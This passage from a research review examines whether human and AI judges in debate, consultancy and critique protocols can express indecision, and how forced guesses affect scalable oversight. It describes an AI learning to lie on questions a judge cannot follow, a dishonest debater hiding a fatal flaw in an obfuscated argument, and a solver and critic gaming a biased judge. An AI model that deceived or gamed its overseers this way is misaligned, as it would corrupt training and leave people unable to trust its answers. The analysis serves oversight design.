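An experiment with an AI judge gives this argument some support. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored responses one at a time and often gave two responses the same score. In 3,662 of these tied pairs, a reference standard favoured one response. When GPT-5 compared the two responses directly, it named a winner almost every time and was right in 78.5 percent of cases. Many of the original ties had therefore occurred because GPT-5 used the scale coarsely, even though it could tell the responses apart. But the improvement came from asking for a direct comparison rather than from removing the option to answer "tie", which was still available. The test also excluded pairs that were truly equal.

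The argument for forced choices depends on raters making independent errors. Liu, Pan and colleagues illustrate it with Francis Galton's report of a contest to guess the weight of an ox. The average of 787 guesses was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. If everyone had first heard the same confident estimate of 1,400 pounds, the average would probably have moved towards that estimate, and more guesses from people who had heard it would not have corrected the error.

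Even a weak shared influence is costly. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ raters are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters who have read the same critique are worth about ten independent raters, and hiring more of them can never raise the total above ten.

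## Can scalable oversight work if judges rarely say they are undecided?

Scalable oversight can work with judges who never say "I can't tell", but only if their guesses don't favour wrong answers in ways an AI system can learn to exploit. Most versions of debate, consultancy and AI critique don't let judges record doubt. Two recent studies required human judges to choose an answer or give a probability, so they show how judges' confidence and accuracy change, but not how willing judges are to abstain.

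### Where "I can't tell" would fit

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set out the original rules of debate. Two AI systems each state an answer and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which of them won. The game is zero-sum, and the rules include no undecided verdict.

In one example from Irving and colleagues, a judge has to decide where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could feel sure after each statement and change her mind after the next, so the debate continues until one side has nothing useful to add. Saying "I can't tell" halfway through would only be a reason to hear more, but it becomes a verdict if she still doesn't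 know when the debaters have finished. Sometimes she can't know, and Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss, which nobody can usefully debate if the coin stays hidden.

A developer can also ask the judge for a probability instead of a winner. If the judge gives the first debater a probability $p$ of being right, that debater's reward is $p$ and the other's is $1-p$. At 0.5 the rewards are equal, so neither debater gains an advantage from the side it argued.

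In consultancy, a score of 0.5 for "I can't tell" isn't neutral, because there is no opponent to get the other half. A consultant that bluffs about something the judge can't check gets 0.5, whereas it would get zero if the judge caught the bluff. If the developer counts "I can't tell" as a rejection, the bluff scores zero, but so does a true answer that the judge can't verify. The same problem arises in "open" consultancy, where the AI system chooses which answer to argue for.

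In AI critique, one system proposes an answer, a second criticises it, and a judge decides whether the answer is correct. The critic may find no mistake but still be unsure whether there is one, and the judge may be unable to tell whether an objection is sound. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic had to agree or disagree and the judge had to choose "correct" or "incorrect", so neither could express this doubt in its verdict.

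### What a forced guess rewards

Suppose a judge watches 100 debates in which one side argues for the true answer and the other for a false one. She can follow 80 of them and picks the true side in 76 of those. In the other 20 she can't tell which side is right, but she has to choose, and she picks the false side 60 percent of the time. The table gives the average reward in those 20 debates.

| What the judge does when she can't tell | True side earns | False side earns |
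|---|---|---|
| Says "undecided" (0.5 each) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Picks a side and is wrong 60% of the time | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The true side still wins 84 of the 100 debates, so the developer may think that training rewards honesty. But if the AI system can recognise the 20 questions that the judge can't follow, it gets the most reward by lying on those and telling the truth on the other 80. Under the formula for a trained chatbot in the previous section, with $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 0.2 makes the false answer about seven times as likely as the true one, if both were equally likely before training. Deciding those 20 debates by coin toss would make training noisier but wouldn't favour either answer.

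*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes evaluating oversight methods by how far they favour truth-telling over deception. One simple measure is the true side's average reward minus the false side's. Here it is 0.68 over all 100 debates but −0.2 over the 20 hard ones, where the false side earned more on average. To notice this, the developer has to know which debates were hard for the judge, and an "undecided" button would have marked them.

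Repeated votes can partly capture a judge's indecision. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and each side's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes for the solver gave it 0.75 and its critic 0.25. An undecided judge will tend to split its votes and reward both sides about equally, even though each vote names a winner.

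Without a critic, the solver learned to win votes with wrong solutions, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones for much longer. The solver's peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7 percent with a critic, 72.6 percent without one, and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

But in early trials the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. Split votes reveal doubt only when the judge is torn, and a biased judge can cast all eight votes the same way for the same bad reason.

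### When nobody can find the mistake

Sometimes a debater can make a question undecidable on purpose. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. They tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step contains the error.

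Their simplest example is a huge number that a quick test shows is not prime, but whose factors are very hard to find. The dishonest debater says the number is prime because it has no factors below some value and none above it. The honest debater knows at least one of these claims is false but can't say which. The dishonest debater can then split each claim into claims about smaller ranges, and almost every range the judge checks will contain no factor.

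Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps, and the judge thinks it equally likely that all of them are sound or that exactly one is wrong. She checks 20 steps at random and finds no mistake. If there were one, she would still have had a 98 percent chance of missing it, so the probability that the argument is sound is now

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.98} \approx 0.505.$$

A judge who checks 20 steps and finds no errors should be almost exactly as undecided as before. She would have to check 889 steps to be 90 percent sure. If those 20 steps reassure her enough to vote for the argument, she is making a mistake, even though every step she checked was correct.

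Long honest arguments can also leave a judge unsure. Barnes and Christiano found that judges often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single step to favour the honest side. If an argument needs 50 independent steps and the judge is 99 percent sure of each, she should be only about 61 percent sure of the conclusion. "Undecided" can therefore be the right verdict whether the claim is true or false.

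If the judge honestly says "I can't tell" and the debaters split the reward evenly, the dishonest debater earns no more than the honest one but still has a reason to obfuscate. A dishonest debater who would earn zero in a clear argument can earn 0.5 by making it so complicated that the judge gives up.

### Letting one side win on doubt

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) change the rules of debate so that the debater who builds the argument loses if nobody can find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then says whether a probability is too high or too low and breaks that claim down further. This continues until the remaining claim is small enough for a human to judge.

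Suppose the prover offers ten claims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover challenges is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover obfuscates again at the next level, the error falls to about 0.01. The prover's reward is proportional to the errors it identifies, so the estimator can keep that reward small by giving sensible odds, without finding the false claim.

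The protocol rejects an honest prover's answer, even a true one, if the prover can't find a stable argument for it. An argument is stable if, when each smaller claim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$, for some fairly small $\rho$. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to erase the majority, so $\rho = 4$. An argument in which all 50 steps must be right is less stable, with $\rho = 50$.

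Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, an honest prover with a stable argument can win, and that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover without using much more computing power. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in how an earlier version defined stability.

The proof assumes that the human judges the last small claim correctly, so even a few wrong guesses could undermine its guarantee. An honest prover is guaranteed an average payoff of $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the depth of the argument. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 2$, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. Reversing the human's answer can change the last round's payoff by 1, so a judge who gets 2 percent of these final claims wrong, always to the honest prover's disadvantage, could cancel the guarantee. The researchers don't state this result, but it follows from their payoff formulas. It suggests that judges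 still need a way to say that they can't decide the small claims.

### Judges who know what the AI answered

Real judges may also lean towards an answer before any debate begins. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew an AI system's answer and knew that the system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

Their first study had 192 participants from Prolific. Each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave an answer and a probability, talked to GPT-3.5, and then revised both. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation.

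Participants answered about 55 percent of questions correctly before talking with the model and 71 percent afterward. They would have reached 75 percent by copying the model's direct answers. The probability they gave to the model's answer rose from about 53 to 81 percent. Of the 192 questions the model had gotten wrong, participants got 72 right, or 38 percent. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer.

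Reading arguments for both answers made people less inclined to move towards the model's answer. In an exploratory analysis, it also made them more accurate when the model was wrong. Overall accuracy was 73 percent with the arguments and 69 percent without them, not a significant difference. Recchia and colleagues report a similar pattern with AI judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), where hearing the other side helped when the supervised model was wrong but gave no consistent advantage overall.

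However, people who read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities. People who did not read both trusted the model more, and their higher confidence was usually justified because the model was usually right. Encouraging doubt can therefore help judges catch errors while making their confidence scores less accurate on average.

In the second study, 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was again right 75 percent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received AI-written suggestions for what to look up. The group with suggestions was right 73 percent of the time, and the group without them 74 percent. Ten people who did the research with no AI help also averaged 73 percent.

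After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than they had been just after reading it, even when it was wrong. The same was true of the 39 who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any part of the AI's explanation. That is the same mistake as trusting a 1,000-step argument after checking 20 steps and finding no errors. The research did help somewhat, because participants moved less towards the AI's answer when it was wrong. But a judge who planned to abstain below a certain confidence would have been less likely to abstain on the AI's errors after 20 minutes of checking than before.

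Both models are far out of date, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about current systems. The studies are more useful as evidence about judges, who will probably trust a model at least as much when it is right more often. Recchia and colleagues also warn that judges who can guess what the AI would say can be biased even without seeing its answer.

Neither study gave people a separate way to abstain, but they could answer with a probability of 50 percent. The first study counted that as wrong and the second as half right. The main results don't show how often people chose it.

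### Judges who had to pick a side

The strongest recent evidence in favour of debate comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a study by Carro and colleagues with 507 human judges. The questions were about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules. Judges chose between two statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy acting as a consultant, and answered again. Some groups also discussed the question or answered a related one.

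| | Judges | Correct before | Correct after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58.2 | 67.9 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57.4 | 73.4 |

After a debate, 21 percent of judges switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and 4 percent switched the other way. With a consultant, 20 percent switched to the right statement and 23 percent to the wrong one. Consultancy raised confidence by 16 points without improving accuracy, so a judge who answers only when she feels sure would answer more often without being more accurate.

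The debate group had more room to improve because its judges started below 50 percent accuracy. Carro and colleagues had roughly balanced the groups between people with true and false beliefs about the general topic, and many false beliefs carried over to the specific questions. In the debate group, 59 percent of first answers were wrong. This is close to the 60 percent in the invented example above, but it reflects how the judges were selected as well as what people generally believe. Debate's final advantage over consultancy is about nine percentage points, with a standard error of nearly eight, so it is less certain than the improvement within the debate group.

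Carro and colleagues also formed 72 groups of three judges who had seen the same debate, and combined their answers afterwards. Majority voting was right 62.5 percent of the time after the debate. Giving more weight to confident judges raised this to 65.3 percent, the best result in the study, though the difference is only two groups. Judges with low initial confidence gained about four points more from debate than confident ones, but this could easily be due to chance.

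Every judge had to choose a statement, including those who reported almost no confidence in their choice. The separate confidence rating recorded some of their doubt, but it doesn't show which judges would have abstained if allowed.

The researchers did test one way of suppressing disagreement among AI judges. They put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel and gave some of them false beliefs. The panel's accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent when it had to reach a consensus, but hardly changed when it could finish without agreeing. Judges in the minority switched sides about twice as often when the panel had to agree.

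### How much error can a protocol absorb?

Accepting a wrong answer can do more damage in training than rejecting a right one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* argues that the first mistake teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward. If the first is three times as harmful, a judge should accept an answer only when she thinks it is more than 75 percent likely to be right, and reject the rest. But a model that earns nothing for true answers that are hard to verify may learn to avoid giving them.

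The paper tested AI judges on programming problems and visual puzzles, using five pairs of stronger and weaker models. In three pairs, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points when a critic was added, while the number of right answers it rejected changed little. A single critique gave most of the benefit.

In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and adding it didn't help. The judge also checked the answers much less often when it had a critique, and treated the critic's opinion as evidence in itself. This resembles automation bias in people. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that developers should test whether judges still check answers after reading a critique.

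*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, by Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, works out how many mistakes a human reviewer can make. The reviewer asks an AI system for details of its argument and checks them one at a time. She accepts the claim after enough checks pass, and rejects it if a check fails or she runs out of rounds. For example, someone reviewing a conference schedule could check one randomly chosen speaker or room requirement against the records. The AI can't know in advance which one she will pick.

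The proof requires whoever uses the method to supply limits on how often a check can pass a false claim and how often the reviewer carries out a check incorrectly. Suppose that, after allowing for the reviewer's mistakes, each check passes a false claim at most half the time and a true claim at least 98 percent of the time, whatever happened in earlier checks.

| Passed checks required | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
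|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 98% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 94% |
| 5 | 3% | 90% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 87% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 82% |

A developer who can tolerate accepting 5 percent of false claims and rejecting 10 percent of true ones could require five checks. With these error rates, no number of checks would keep the share of false claims accepted below 1 percent and still guarantee that 90 percent of true claims pass. If true claims passed each check 99 percent of the time, seven checks would meet both targets.

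These figures assume that the reviewer can finish every check. Suppose instead that a fifth of the checks on true claims are too hard for her to finish, and that on false claims a dishonest AI answers so confusingly that she can't finish any check that would have exposed the error. She still needs five passes.

| How she counts an unfinished check | False claim accepted | True claim accepted |
|---|---|---|
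| As a pass | 100% | 92% |
| As a failure | 3% | 30% |
| Not at all, with at most seven checks in total | 23% | 77% |
| Not at all, with no limit on checks | 100% | 90% |

If fluent answers lead reviewers to tick "passed" when they should say "I couldn't check this", the review gives no protection against this AI. Letting reviewers say they couldn't check is safe only if retries are limited. Even then, the developer has to choose between letting more false claims through and losing more true ones.

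Zhang, Foster and Sedoc ran their simulations with AI systems in both roles, so the results don't show how often people make mistakes on such checks. Someone would have to measure that for each task before relying on the guarantee.

### Is a confidence score enough?

Judges arguably don't need an "undecided" option if they report well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that answers they give a 70 percent chance are right 70 percent of the time. A probability provides more information than an "undecided" response, and a developer can convert it into an abstention later by discarding judgments below a threshold suited to the stakes.

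Payment can also reward honest probabilities. Barnes and Christiano describe a debater who says that a claim is 99.99 percent certain when the honest figure is 98 percent. If the judge picks whoever turned out closer to the truth, the overconfident debater wins 98 percent of the time. A logarithmic score fixes this by giving each debater the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. The honest debater then averages −0.10, which is higher than the overconfident debater's −0.18. A developer could pay human judges in a similar way on questions with known answers.

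Results from Carro and colleagues partly support this view. They pooled the judges who had read debates about the question they were answering, including those who later discussed it with other people. Before any discussion, 61 percent of these judges' answers were right. Of the 28 percent of answers given with a confidence of at least 85, 75 percent were right. This implies about 56 percent for the rest, so the confidence ratings did separate better answers from worse ones.

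But 75 percent is well below 85. Judges may not have meant 85 as a probability, since the scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", but a developer who read it as one would accept too many errors. If the threshold for answering is 90 percent, even the most confident quarter of these answers would not be reliable enough.

The rise in confidence under consultancy is a more serious problem, because a fixed confidence cutoff would accept more answers even though they were no more accurate. Offering an explicit "I can't tell" option doesn't necessarily avoid this, since participants in the film experiments almost stopped using it once they had AI advice.

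Even when judges' confidence scores are good, an explicit option to say "I cannot judge" is useful because a score of 50 percent is ambiguous. Like a tie, it can mean either that the two sides seemed equally strong or that the judge understood neither, and a more expert judge is much more likely to help in the second case. Developers could also distinguish the two cases by asking judges to give a reason for their confidence score.

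Someone also has to act on the doubt, however judges express it. Recchia and colleagues' first study counted a probability of 50 percent as wrong, just as a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking scored "can't confidently assess" as wrong. Judges who learn this have a reason to report 51 percent even when they are undecided.

For ordinary labelling, a developer can correct overconfident scores by comparing them with known answers. If answers given with 85 percent confidence are right 75 percent of the time, the developer can treat 85 as 75. This works less well for scalable oversight, because nobody can check the answers to the questions that matter most. If an AI system argued honestly on the test questions and dishonestly on the others, the judges' scores would still look well calibrated.

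## Which designs keep people willing to say they cannot judge?

Paying for accuracy seems to be the only proposed remedy that researchers have tested by counting how often people with AI advice abstain, and it brought back only a few abstentions. Most other evidence comes from research on over-reliance, which usually measures how often people agree with the AI, how often they switch to its answer, and how far they move towards it (reviewed in Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*). *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four outcomes for cases where a person and an AI first disagree, based on whether the person starts out right or wrong and whether they then change their answer. None of the four covers someone who starts out undecided.

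### Paying for accuracy

A penalty for errors makes people answer only when they are more confident, and holding them accountable for their accuracy may do the same. In the film experiments, gaining or losing ten cents per answer raised abstention among people with AI advice to at most 8 percent, far below the level without it.

One reason may be that the penalty was too small for people who felt so sure. In Study 2, participants with AI and money at stake had an average confidence of 73.5 percent, but because gains and losses were equal, answering had the higher expected payoff at any confidence above 50 percent. If a right answer earns ten cents, someone 73.5 percent confident does better by abstaining only if a wrong answer loses more than about 28 cents, or if it loses ten cents and "I don't know" earns about five. Nobody seems to have tried either scheme with AI advice. Paying for abstentions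 would also attract people who want to finish early, so a project that did it would need some test questions that any competent rater can answer.

### Answering before seeing the advice

People who have to answer before seeing the AI's answer must at least look at the item, and they then have their own opinion to compare with the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, or making people think before they can accept advice. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), it may reduce over-reliance but require more effort. The closest evidence on abstention comes from the six radiologists who graded prostate scans before seeing the AI's result. After seeing it, they used the equivocal category about as often as before, but no comparison group saw the AI's result from the start.

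The method can protect abstentions only if "I can't judge" is an option for the first answer. If it is, the software can save both the first and final answers, so the abstention stays on record even when the rater then copies the AI. In the earlier example with 1,000 items, an employer who recorded first answers could send the second reviewer all 330 items that unassisted reviewers would refer, instead of only 30.

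But people may give a different first answer if they know that advice will follow. A rater might click "can't judge" to see the AI's label sooner, much as participants in the Internet experiment by Risko's team said "don't know" and then looked up the answer. Recording an answer can also make people stick to it, which may have happened with the dermatologists who rated lesions before seeing the AI's rating.

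### Sending people the uncertain cases

A developer can let the AI decide the cases it is confident about and send the rest to people. This keeps the AI's most confident verdicts away from raters and leaves them more time for hard cases, but it doesn't make them more willing to abstain.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from the Gemini chatbot's answers to real users. Three specially trained raters checked each sentence to produce the answer key. The researchers also trained an AI fact-checker, which split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotes, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

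| Who judged | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 75.1% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence but not its verdict | 91.3% |

The first figure is the average for individual raters, while the last two rows use majority votes. People judged only 280 sentences under the routing rule. The AI was right on 60.5 percent of these and the unassisted majority on 71.3 percent, a gain of about 30 correct answers, or 1.6 percent of the full set. The researchers chose the 62 percent cutoff using the same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

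Routing also leaves many errors unreviewed. The AI got about 236 sentences wrong, and only about 111 of those were among the 280 sent to people. No one saw the other 125, so no one could say they were unable to judge them. A developer could estimate the number of these errors by sending people a random sample of the cases where the AI was confident. In this dataset, a sample of 200 would contain about 15 errors.

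### Evidence without a verdict

Showing people only the material behind a verdict might help if the verdict itself gives them something to copy. Jain and colleagues compared ten conditions, with an average of 72 raters in each. One group had no help, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. For three of the groups, the table gives average individual accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences. The 45 percent is calculated from the other figures in its row.

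| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Quotes helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because a quote can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right but misled people badly when it was wrong. Search results alone made little difference. The opposing arguments did not mislead people, but raters who saw them were only 64.9 percent accurate. These arguments were at least twice as long as any other version, so some raters may have ignored them.

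The quotes were the only form of help that significantly beat no help overall (p = 0.023), but with nine comparisons against the same group, chance could fairly easily produce one result that strong. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, quotes no longer gave a significant advantage. Unassisted raters now got 74.1 percent of the uncertain sentences right, while raters who saw everything, including verdicts and confidence scores, did significantly worse, at 70.0 percent.

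Practice may also explain part of the rise from 89.3 to 91.3 percent. The 89.3 percent figure used unassisted votes from the first round, while the 91.3 percent figure used votes from a later round that was open to earlier participants. In the last round, routing reached 90.3 percent with unassisted raters, 90.5 percent with quotes, and 88.9 percent with verdicts and confidence scores.

Some groups of raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80 percent of their ratings right. The incentive did not significantly raise their overall accuracy, and the AI's wrong verdicts still misled them.

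### The missing count of abstentions

Raters in this study could choose "Can't confidently assess" or skip a sentence, although they were told to try to avoid both. Jain and colleagues scored "Can't confidently assess" as an error and did not report, in the paper or its appendix, how often raters chose it in any condition. Raters also rated their confidence on a four-point scale, but the researchers did not analyse those ratings.

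This makes the benefit of the quotes hard to interpret. Suppose unassisted raters chose "Can't confidently assess" for 10 percent of the sentences and raters with quotes chose it for 2 percent. If three quarters of the additional answers were right, measured accuracy would rise by six points, the whole difference between 67.3 and 73.3 percent, even if the raters' other answers were no better.

However, fewer abstentions can't explain the harm from verdicts. An abstention earned no credit, so replacing one with a wrong answer left the score unchanged. Accuracy on the AI's errors fell from 61.5 to about 45 percent, so people must have given up correct answers. Google DeepMind presumably still has the counts for all ten conditions, each with roughly 2,600 ratings. Publishing them would allow a direct test of nine designs.

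*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring abstention. Its 208 participants saw a claim, an AI system's verdict and its certainty, and could open two documents on which the verdict was based. They then chose between "Use AI Prediction" and "Do more research". The researchers switched to this choice because people in trial sessions, when asked whether the claim was true, often read the documents and ignored the AI.

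Participants mostly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. Choosing "Do more research" resembles escalation, but participants who were certain the AI was wrong also had to choose it. Every participant saw an AI verdict, so the experiment can't show whether the documents kept people as willing to ask for more research as they would have been without AI.

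Evidence has to be easy to read and has to support the answer. Warren and colleagues put the documents in the same window, partly because a study they cite found that people opened linked sources only 22 to 28 percent of the time. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites research suggesting that citations can increase trust even when they support an answer poorly.

### When to automate and what to disclose

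Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out which cases an AI should decide alone and what it should tell people about the others. Their method needs one measurement, $V(x)$, which is how often people judge a statement correctly after an AI gives it a probability $x$ of being true. Deciding by the AI's probability alone is right with probability $\max(x, 1-x)$. The designer should therefore automate a case when

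$$\max(x, 1-x) > V(x).$$

The researchers estimated $V(x)$ by having 1,501 people judge 30 statements each, with probabilities from GPT-4o. When the AI gave a statement a 50 percent chance of being true, people were right 62 percent of the time, so their judgment was useful. When it gave an 81 percent chance, they were right about 79 percent of the time and would have done slightly better by copying the AI. The best rule was to automate judgments of statements with a probability below 33 or above 69 percent and show people the AI's probability for the rest.

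A second experiment with 2,000 new participants tested this rule against alternatives. The table gives the share of correct decisions, including the automated ones. The AI alone would have been right 73.3 percent of the time.

| | People see the AI's probability | People don't see it |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides the confident cases | 74.9% | 74.7% |
| People decide every case | 72.3% | 68.9% |

When the AI handled the cases it was confident about and left the rest to people, showing them its probability made almost no difference to accuracy. Hiding the probability did reduce accuracy when people had to decide every case. In the last round at Google DeepMind, unassisted raters likewise did about as well as raters with quotes. A developer who routes cases by confidence may therefore be able to hide the AI's view and lose very little accuracy. Hiding it is encouraging for abstention, because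 people can't copy an opinion they never see.

People in this experiment relied on the AI too little, unlike the film participants. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in what they had found out themselves. Participants reported using outside sources for 64 percent of statements, and they saw a probability instead of a fluent answer. They still put in less effort when the AI's estimate was more certain, spending about 40 percent less time on a statement with a probability of 100 percent than on one with 50 percent.

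The experiment did not measure abstention. Participants answered on a slider from 0 to 100 percent, and the researchers counted anything above 50 as "true" and everything else, including exactly 50, as "false". They also removed the roughly 3 percent of statements that the database labelled "Not Enough Information", for which "I can't tell" would have been the right answer.

Better AI reduces the gain from routing. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol with web search would be right 86.4 percent of the time alone and 86.7 percent with the best division of labour, in which people would still judge 13.9 percent of statements. The estimate assumes that people respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. When the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors, they traced 12 to wrong or ambiguous entries in the answer key. A reviewer who could only answer "true" or "false"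 could not have flagged the ambiguous ones.

### Telling people that the AI is unsure

Warning people that an answer may be wrong may make them less confident in it and more likely to abstain. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong on half of them. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw a score for the whole answer, scores for each step of the argument, or red shading on words the model had been less likely to choose.

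Scores for the whole answer or for each step made people less confident in their own answers. The researchers did not measure abstention, but lower confidence should lead to more of it if people's threshold for abstaining stays the same. Shaded words instead made people agree with the AI more. Scores for each step also led people to do less of their own checking, such as searching the Internet. No version reliably improved accuracy.

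The Google DeepMind results are a reason for caution. The AI's confidence was never above 62 percent on the uncertain sentences, yet raters who saw that confidence score with its verdict did worse when the AI was wrong than raters with no help. How the AI words its uncertainty may matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a study in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

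### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

An AI that abstains on some items goes further than one that only warns people, because it gives them no answer to copy on those items. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how abstention changes people's response to the advice they do receive. Their 455 participants made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. They picked an option, saw the AI's response, and could then change their choice.

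One group received advice every time. The other saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions, after the researchers explained that the AI would advise when its input seemed helpful. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

| | Advice every time | AI abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Self-perceived experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
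| Others (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among the others was not significant on its own, but the difference between the two groups' responses was. For the self-perceived experts, AI abstention seems to have prevented a decline. When their first choice was wrong, those who received constant advice accepted the advice 57 percent of the time early on and 41 percent later. With AI abstention, acceptance went from 61 to 67 percent. These experts also found the task less mentally demanding, although the researchers estimate this explains only about two of the 15 percentage points.

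None of this shows that people regain their willingness to abstain. Participants had to choose an option both before and after the advice, so they could never decline to judge. The outcome measured was how often they accepted the advice, and an increase in acceptance is not an increase in abstention. The advice was also always sound. If an AI is sometimes wrong, the same increase could mean that people accept more of its errors.

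The software also withheld advice at random, so missing advice did not indicate which decisions were hard. A real system would mostly withhold advice on difficult questions, and people might learn to be careful with those. They could well return to saying "I can't judge" there, since they would have no answer to copy. But the harmful errors come from the questions the AI does answer, and people might trust those answers more because it withholds others.

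### A random group without AI

A low abstention rate among assisted raters may be good or bad. To find out which, a developer needs to know how often similar people would abstain on similar items without help. The simplest way is to choose some raters at random and hide the AI's suggestions from them. Hiding suggestions on random items for everyone is cheaper, but raters can keep leaning towards the software's labels after the suggestions stop, as happened with one of the medical datasets described earlier. Raters with and without suggestions need the same pay and the same "can't judge" button, separate from any option for a tie.

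The AI should also label the items in the unassisted group, with its labels hidden from the raters, so that the developer can compare how often raters abstain on items the AI got right and on items it got wrong. In this invented example, the AI is right on 90 percent of items, and its suggestions halve the abstention rate in two projects.

| Abstention rate | No suggestions | Project A, with suggestions | Project B, with suggestions |
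|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 8% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| AI wrong | 28% | 27.5% | 1.4% |
| All items | 10% | 5% | 5% |

In Project A, most of the doubts that the suggestions removed were unnecessary. In Project B, raters almost stopped flagging the AI's errors. Both projects have the same overall rates, so a developer who looked only at those would miss the difference. To find out where the AI was wrong, the developer needs trusted answers from experts for a random sample that includes items nobody flagged.

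### Coverage against selective accuracy

Plotting coverage (the share of items answered) against selective accuracy (accuracy on those items) helps show whether assisted raters are just answering more or have also gained or lost information. Suppose unassisted raters give a best answer and a confidence rating for every item. A researcher can accept only the answers above a high confidence cutoff, then gradually lower the cutoff. This traces a curve on which accuracy usually falls as coverage rises. If the assisted group's result lies on that curve, the AI seems only to have lowered their threshold for answering. A result above the curve suggests that the AI gave them useful information, and a result below it suggests that the AI misled them.

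The third film study shows how this works even without the full curve. If the unaided participants with money at stake had answered as many questions as the AI group and got every additional one wrong, they would still have been right on 29 percent of the questions they answered. The AI group was right on 17 percent, so a lower threshold for answering can't alone explain its result.

Asking raters how confident they are may itself discourage them from abstaining, as Marcoccia and colleagues suspected after their second study, so a separate group of unassisted raters should provide the curve.

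### How many labels are enough?

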